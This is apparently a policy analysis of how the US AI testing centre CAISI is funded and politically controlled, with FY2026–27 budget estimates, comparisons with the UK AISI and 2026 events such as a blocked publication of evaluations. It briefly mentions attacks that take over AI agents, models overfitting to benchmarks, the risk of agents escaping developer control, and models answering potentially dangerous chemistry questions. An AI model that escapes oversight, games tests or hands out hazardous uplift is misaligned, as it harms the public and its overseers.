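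Fees in the United States also require a statute, and often an appropriation. The fees in the draft Great American AI Act would require only the statute, but Congress has not taken up the draft. Even an established power to charge fees can expire. The Patent Office's power to set its own fees had to be renewed in 2026, and the Senate draft that would extend the Technology Modernization Fund includes a clause on that power.

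### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress tried to give the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stronger protection than any of these arrangements would provide. It created the bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis, to police lenders. Each quarter the director tells the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, how much the bureau needs, and the Federal Reserve must pay that amount, up to an annual cap. The law exempts the money from review by the appropriations committees.

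Payday lenders argued that this violated the Constitution's rule that money leaves the Treasury only through appropriations. The Supreme Court rejected their argument by seven votes to two in May 2024, in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it. The 2010 act identified both. Congress can therefore fund an agency permanently, and could in principle do so for CAISI.

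This protection was weaker than it looked, because Congress had given up its annual vote on the bureau's budget but could still change the law that set the cap. In 2025 Senate Republicans proposed to reduce the cap to zero. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that they could not do this in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority, so they cut it from 12 per cent to 6.5 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The bureau's maximum fell by 43 per cent, from $785.4 million in 2024 to $445 million, according to American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026).

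#### A director who did not ask for money

The bureau gets money only if its director requests it. In early 2025 Trump made Russell Vought, who also ran OMB, its acting director. Vought wanted to close the bureau. That November the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, gave him a reason not to ask for more funding. The 2010 act says the money comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The office interpreted "earnings" as profits, and the Federal Reserve's expenses had exceeded its income since 2022.

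On 30 December 2025, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled that "earnings" meant everything the Federal Reserve earned. She called the new interpretation an "unsupported and transparent attempt to starve" the CFPB, Fortune (2025) reported. Vought then requested $145 million for the second quarter of FY2026, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Requests $145 Million in Funding After Court Order*.

Judge Edward Davila reached a similar conclusion in California in March 2026, in a case brought by three community groups (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds*, 2026). In September a third judge held that the attempt to halt the funding was unlawful and unconstitutional (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026).

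Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) defends the administration's reading. It argues that "earnings" naturally means profits, and that letting the bureau draw on a loss-making central bank creates a problem under the Appropriations Clause. The argument has some force, because the Federal Reserve normally sends its surplus to the Treasury, and while it was making losses it had no surplus for the bureau to share. But the bureau received its money throughout those years, and no one in government objected.

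Vought also tried to shrink the bureau directly. The administration first planned to dismiss up to 90 per cent of staff, and later about two-thirds. An appeals court blocked the second plan in June 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). With so few staff left, the bureau could have made little use of a guaranteed budget.

The funding law did give the bureau's defenders something to enforce. Three judges ruled that officials had to follow it, whereas anyone who sued over CAISI's share of a lump sum would probably lose under *Lincoln v. Vigil*. The law's weak point was the director's discretion. Vought would have had less room to cut off the money if the law had required the Federal Reserve to pay a fixed minimum every quarter without waiting for a request.

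### Democratic control and dependence on industry

In his dissent in the 2024 case, Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected that permanent funding lets an agency escape legislators' control through the budget. An annual vote forces officials to explain themselves. Without it, an agency's opponents need a new law to cut its funding, and a president who likes the agency can veto that law. The objection is stronger for a regulator that can fine companies than for a laboratory that tests companies' models with their consent.

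Thomas answered that Congress had voted on the bureau's funding when it passed the 2010 act. The 2025 cut supports his argument, since a later majority lowered the cap without much difficulty. The EU judgments provide a similar check on the Commission by giving Parliament and the Council a chance to block the method for calculating the fee. Legislators can also combine the two approaches by guaranteeing a minimum for several years and voting annually on anything above it.

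A different concern with industry money is that companies may bargain for terms that weaken oversight. Fees from drug companies pay for about two-thirds of the US Food and Drug Administration's work on human medicines. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the agency and the industry negotiate what the companies will get in return, including deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. The agency disputed some of their data. If the finding is right, the harm came from the deadlines the companies negotiated, and a fee without such a bargain would avoid it.

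AI supervision would have fewer payers than drug regulation. If three developers provided most of an office's income, the failure or departure of one would leave a large gap, and officials might hesitate to restrict a model that generated much of a payer's revenue. The Digital Services Act formula reduces the risk of a gap by dividing the cost of supervision among the companies that remain. Taxpayers can also fairly argue that companies should pay for the risks their products create. Much depends on whether a company can refuse to pay. A developer that disliked a test result could stop giving to the Alignment Project the next day, but it would still owe a statutory fee.

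## What the money buys and what it does not

With a budget of up to $10 million a year, CAISI can afford about 29 people, or about 22 if it also pays for computing and outside contracts. These numbers follow from a cost estimate IFP published in May 2026. IFP thought a "limited" CAISI would need $26 million a year, and an "equipped" one would need $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. CAISI had about $15 million at the time, including half of its loan from the Technology Modernization Fund.

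More money would let CAISI test more models, but it would not guarantee that anyone acted on the results. In 2026, while the centre's appropriation stayed the same, the administration replaced its new head, stopped it from publishing evaluations and restricted two models with little input from the centre's staff.

### The cost of a larger CAISI

IFP estimated how many employees CAISI would need for each task assigned to it in the AI Action Plan, the White House's AI strategy of July 2025. It spoke to people at organisations that evaluate AI models and looked at staffing in similar bodies. For every employee it assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the main federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Benefits, buildings and administration bring the full cost of each employee to about $350,000. IFP took the ratio of full cost to salary, roughly 1.8 to 1, from NIST's accounts.

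To the cost of staff, IFP adds 10 per cent for other overheads. It then adds 10 per cent of the subtotal for contracts and grants, and 8 per cent for computing:

annual budget = number of staff × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18

| Annual budget | Staff if all the money pays for people | Staff after other overheads, contracts and computing |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (FY2026 ceiling) | 29 | 22 |
| $15 million (with the loan) | 43 | 33 |
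| $27 million (FY2027 request) | 77 | 59 |
| $84 million (IFP's "equipped" centre) | 240 | 185 |

The $27 million request would therefore pay for IFP's limited version. Such a centre could run its core tests on new American and foreign models and meet with industry twice a year, but it would have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies or help companies protect their models from theft. The equipped version would do all of this. As IFP acknowledges, the Action Plan only recommends these tasks, so CAISI could leave some of them undone without breaking the law.

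The largest item in the $84 million is $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. Running the tests and following the progress of AI would cost $13.7 million. IFP expects a test to last many years before it needs a major update, which would free engineers for other work. That looks optimistic. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test itself. Keeping the questions secret helps, but a test can also become too easy as models improve.

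NIST's FY2027 request closely matches IFP's estimate of what a job at CAISI costs, though the two differ on how many jobs the centre needs. NIST's increase of $16.1 million comes to $472,000 for each of its 34 new posts, and IFP's method gives $454,000. IFP assumes a much higher salary than NIST, which planned to pay its recruits an average of about $145,500 and none of them more than $169,279, but NIST allowed more for contracts and equipment.

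The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research and advocacy group, has proposed a more expensive "CAISI+" in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The center would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The set-up cost alone would be at least 15 times CAISI's annual appropriation.

Much of the difference comes from security. Some tests require a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who stole them would have the model. FAS wants a computing centre that is cut off from outside networks and could withstand an attack by a foreign government. IFP sets aside less than $6 million a year for all computing. FAS would also have the centre's director warn the president directly about urgent AI threats, which is closer to the work of an intelligence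 agency than to anything NIST does now.

Both organisations want a larger CAISI, and neither looked for the cheapest way to do the work. IFP's comparison with Britain is the weakest part of its case. It calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of government spending as Britain does. Britain's £66 million is about 0.005 per cent of its annual public spending of about £1.35 trillion. The same share of roughly $7 trillion in US federal spending is about $340 million. IFP may have counted only part of Britain's spending.

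### What NIST expects to produce

NIST's budget request contains a forecast of what CAISI would do with the extra money. It counts published reports on tests of advanced models:

| | 2027 | 2028 | Each year from 2029 to 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Without the increase | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The increase would produce 31 more reports over the five years. From 2029 CAISI would have about 2.5 times as much money as now and publish 2.4 times as many reports, so NIST does not expect a larger centre to publish more reports per dollar. The first year would be less productive, partly because the 34 new posts would count as only 25 full-time employees.

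The 2027 budget works out to $3.4 million per report, but that is not the price of a test, because the budget also covers CAISI's guidelines, standards work and confidential results for developers. Its testing work grew in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the budget it had used for two large developers now had to cover five.

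#### How the request steers the work

Under the request, most of the money would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems, covering their abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The rest would go to research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The request lists Chinese models and cyber, chemical and biological threats as subjects for analysis.

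These priorities come from the Action Plan, which asks for research on whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. In slides from March, NIST (2026) lists a CAISI report on how models from the Chinese company DeepSeek "advance CCP narratives". Such a test is fairly easy to design because researchers can compare a model's answers with official statements. Testing for "American values" is much harder because Americans disagree about what those values are, and NIST gives no method for doing so.

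The list of jobs is more conventional. Of the 34 new posts, 29 are for scientists, engineers and other technical specialists, including two experts in offensive cyber operations. Although the centre has "standards" in its name, only one post is for a standards specialist by title.

Measuring results by the number of reports could also influence the work, because it gives NIST's managers a reason to prefer short evaluations to a research project that might take two years and fail. The description of the new money doesn't mention the risk of AI agents escaping their developers' control. NIST wrote it before that summer's incidents, and a budget can't easily account for events that happen after it is written. CAISI's managers could still study this risk as a vulnerability or a security threat, because the categories are broad.

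### CAISI and the British institute

Transformer reported in the summer of 2026 that the UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. That fits the UK institute's £66 million budget for 2025/26 and CAISI's $15 million, which includes the loan. The eight-to-one ratio that ABC News gave in November leaves out the loan, and is the better comparison now that CAISI has received the whole loan. If the British Treasury spreads its additional £120 million over three years, the ratio will rise to about 13 to one at CAISI's current appropriation, or fall to about five to one if Congress provides the full $27 million.

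Transformer also said the British institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, but gave no headcounts. A third of the institute's roughly 250 staff would be about 80 people, far more than CAISI's budget could pay for at IFP's rate. The ratio is more plausible for technical staff. The institute has over a hundred of them, and a third of that is close to the 33 people that $15 million would support.

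The British institute's findings are more visible in recent model testing. Developers publish a new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that the UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

This fits the difference in funding, but it doesn't prove that CAISI found nothing. Its agreements let it share results with developers in confidence, and the developers decide what to publish. CAISI has also published its own work, including a method for finding attacks that take over an AI agent. It used this method to compare American and Chinese models, and according to NIST's slides, the Chinese models were much more vulnerable.

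CAISI also gets work done by people it does not pay. It leads a taskforce on national security testing whose members include the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. More than 290 outside organisations belong to its AI consortium. Under a cooperative research agreement, a federal laboratory may contribute staff and facilities but can't pay its partner.

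In October 2026 Scale AI published the first test from such an agreement with CAISI, a set of 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 per cent, FedScoop reported. In most cases the models answered even when they had identified a question as one that might be dangerous.

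The government chose chemistry as the subject, so CAISI kept some control over the work. But the test appeared 20 months after the partnership was announced, and partners have interests of their own. Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. Partnerships can add to a small budget, but a centre that relied on them for most of its tests would find it harder to show that it was independent of the industry.

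Money is only part of the reason for the British institute's standing. In Transformer's view, the institute has more influence across its government than CAISI has. Transformer also notes that Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, advised the prime minister on AI. Despite its larger budget, the institute went without access to new American models for 17 days in September, when developers withheld them at the White House's request.

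### How the administration controlled CAISI in 2026

#### The removal of Collin Burns

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead CAISI. Transformer reported that the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days later. The department said it had decided on someone else while Burns was still going through the formalities of joining, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. It said the new choice, Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, offered the scientific leadership the centre needed.

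The department did not mention Anthropic, but SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to Burns's ties to the company. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. Few people understand these systems without having worked for a developer. It is reasonable to object when a recent employee of a developer runs the office that tests its models, but the usual remedy is to keep the official out of decisions about the former employer.

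In the same month, the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million. It evidently wanted a larger centre with a different person in charge.

Fall resigned in July after about three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

#### The stop on publishing evaluations

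In early June officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The pause was to last while agencies carried out an executive order Trump signed on 2 June. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

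The order directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. It let the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) agreed that advanced models posed real security risks and that the NSA's expertise was essential. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

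Secrecy is easiest to defend for an unreleased American model, since an attacker could learn from a detailed report which safeguards fail. Even then, CAISI could publish after the developer had fixed the problem. Budd's argument is more persuasive for Chinese models that anyone can download. Hostile users can already test those, so withholding CAISI's findings mainly deprives potential customers of a warning.

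The halt in publishing also undermined NIST's case for more money. NIST's request used the number of published reports to measure the results of the increase, so CAISI could receive the full $27 million, do all the tests and still score zero on that measure. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

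The centre still publishes some other work. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance from the centre. "SI" is the administration's new name for AI, and "uplift" is the help a model gives users beyond what they already know. The guidance covers how to test for uplift, so the centre can publish it without revealing how any particular model performed.

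#### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

Later in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took Mythos and Fable offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that his signature was on the letter. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, and gives Lutnick a smaller part. CAISI belongs to Lutnick's department and seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. The centre also had only a marginal role in the administration's decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

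The administration said it was concerned that the models could carry out cyberattacks. A White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied" and blamed poor communication by Anthropic (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after about two weeks.

Mitchell's *SCOOP* reports that Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers viewed the safeguards more favourably than the officials who restricted the models. CAISI was not allowed to publish its evaluations, so the public heard about this one from Anthropic, which had an interest in describing it favourably because it was under restriction.

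Elected leaders and their appointees should make decisions like this, and nobody has proposed giving CAISI's scientists a veto. British ministers don't have to follow their institute's findings either. The problem in June was that outsiders could not tell whether the evidence had played any part in the decision.

#### Whether a larger budget would have helped

The June order gives some reason to doubt that a staff of 185 would have made the centre harder to ignore. Other departments might have needed its results, but officials do not seem to have given the order's classified testing to the agencies with the most capacity. One of the three chosen was CISA, whose staff the administration had already cut by a third, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The White House was also proposing to cut CISA's budget by a further $700 million.

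CAISI's role in later arrangements is unclear. On 3 August the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it released neither the document nor the measures it would use (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Transformer had reported that CAISI would have a "crucial" role.

By November officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics told ABC News that this could lead the administration to change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought it might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both groups could be right, in which case the centre would gain staff and computers but lose some of its independence.

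CAISI's budget limited how many models it could test and how thoroughly. The evidence from 2026 suggests that the administration controlled the centre mainly through other powers, which it used to decide who ran the centre, what it published and who took part in decisions.

### Research on budgets and political control

In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman compared the effect of budgets with that of other political tools on seven federal agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years. They used records of activities such as inspections and enforcement actions, and looked for changes after an agency got a new head, its budget shifted, a new law passed, Congress sent a signal or the agency was reorganised. All seven agencies responded to political pressure, and appointments had a greater effect than budgets or any of the other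 tools.

Reagan often changed an agency's leadership and its budget around the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. An agency may also change course because it expects a cut, before the cut appears in any budget table. But the ranking matches what happened at CAISI, where changing the director took days and the proposed budget increase was still pending in Congress eight months later.

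In *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation* (1996), Daniel Carpenter treated a budget change as a signal of what politicians want as well as a change in resources. A single cut might be an accident of bargaining, so managers may wait for another before they change their work. The signal also takes longer to have an effect when it passes through more layers of government.

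Carpenter tested this model on the Federal Trade Commission, which is independent, and the Food and Drug Administration, which belongs to a large department. He found that agencies respond to budgets after a delay that depends on how they are organised. CAISI has NIST, the Commerce Department and OMB above it, so a message from Congress would have to pass through all three, while a White House official can telephone CAISI directly.

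Both studies concern regulators, whose inspections and penalties are easy to count. CAISI can't penalise anyone, and one year in a small office is weak evidence for a general rule. Research on drug approvals is closer to CAISI's work, because drug reviewers also examine a product before its release. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Carpenter and colleagues found that the Food and Drug Administration reviewed drugs faster when it had more staff, and that it mattered much less whether taxpayers or companies paid for the staff.

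CAISI would probably benefit from extra staff in the same way. The June order invites developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. Teams of 22 and 59 would have the same 30 days, but the larger team could test for cyber, chemical and biological risks at the same time and still have people free to check the results.
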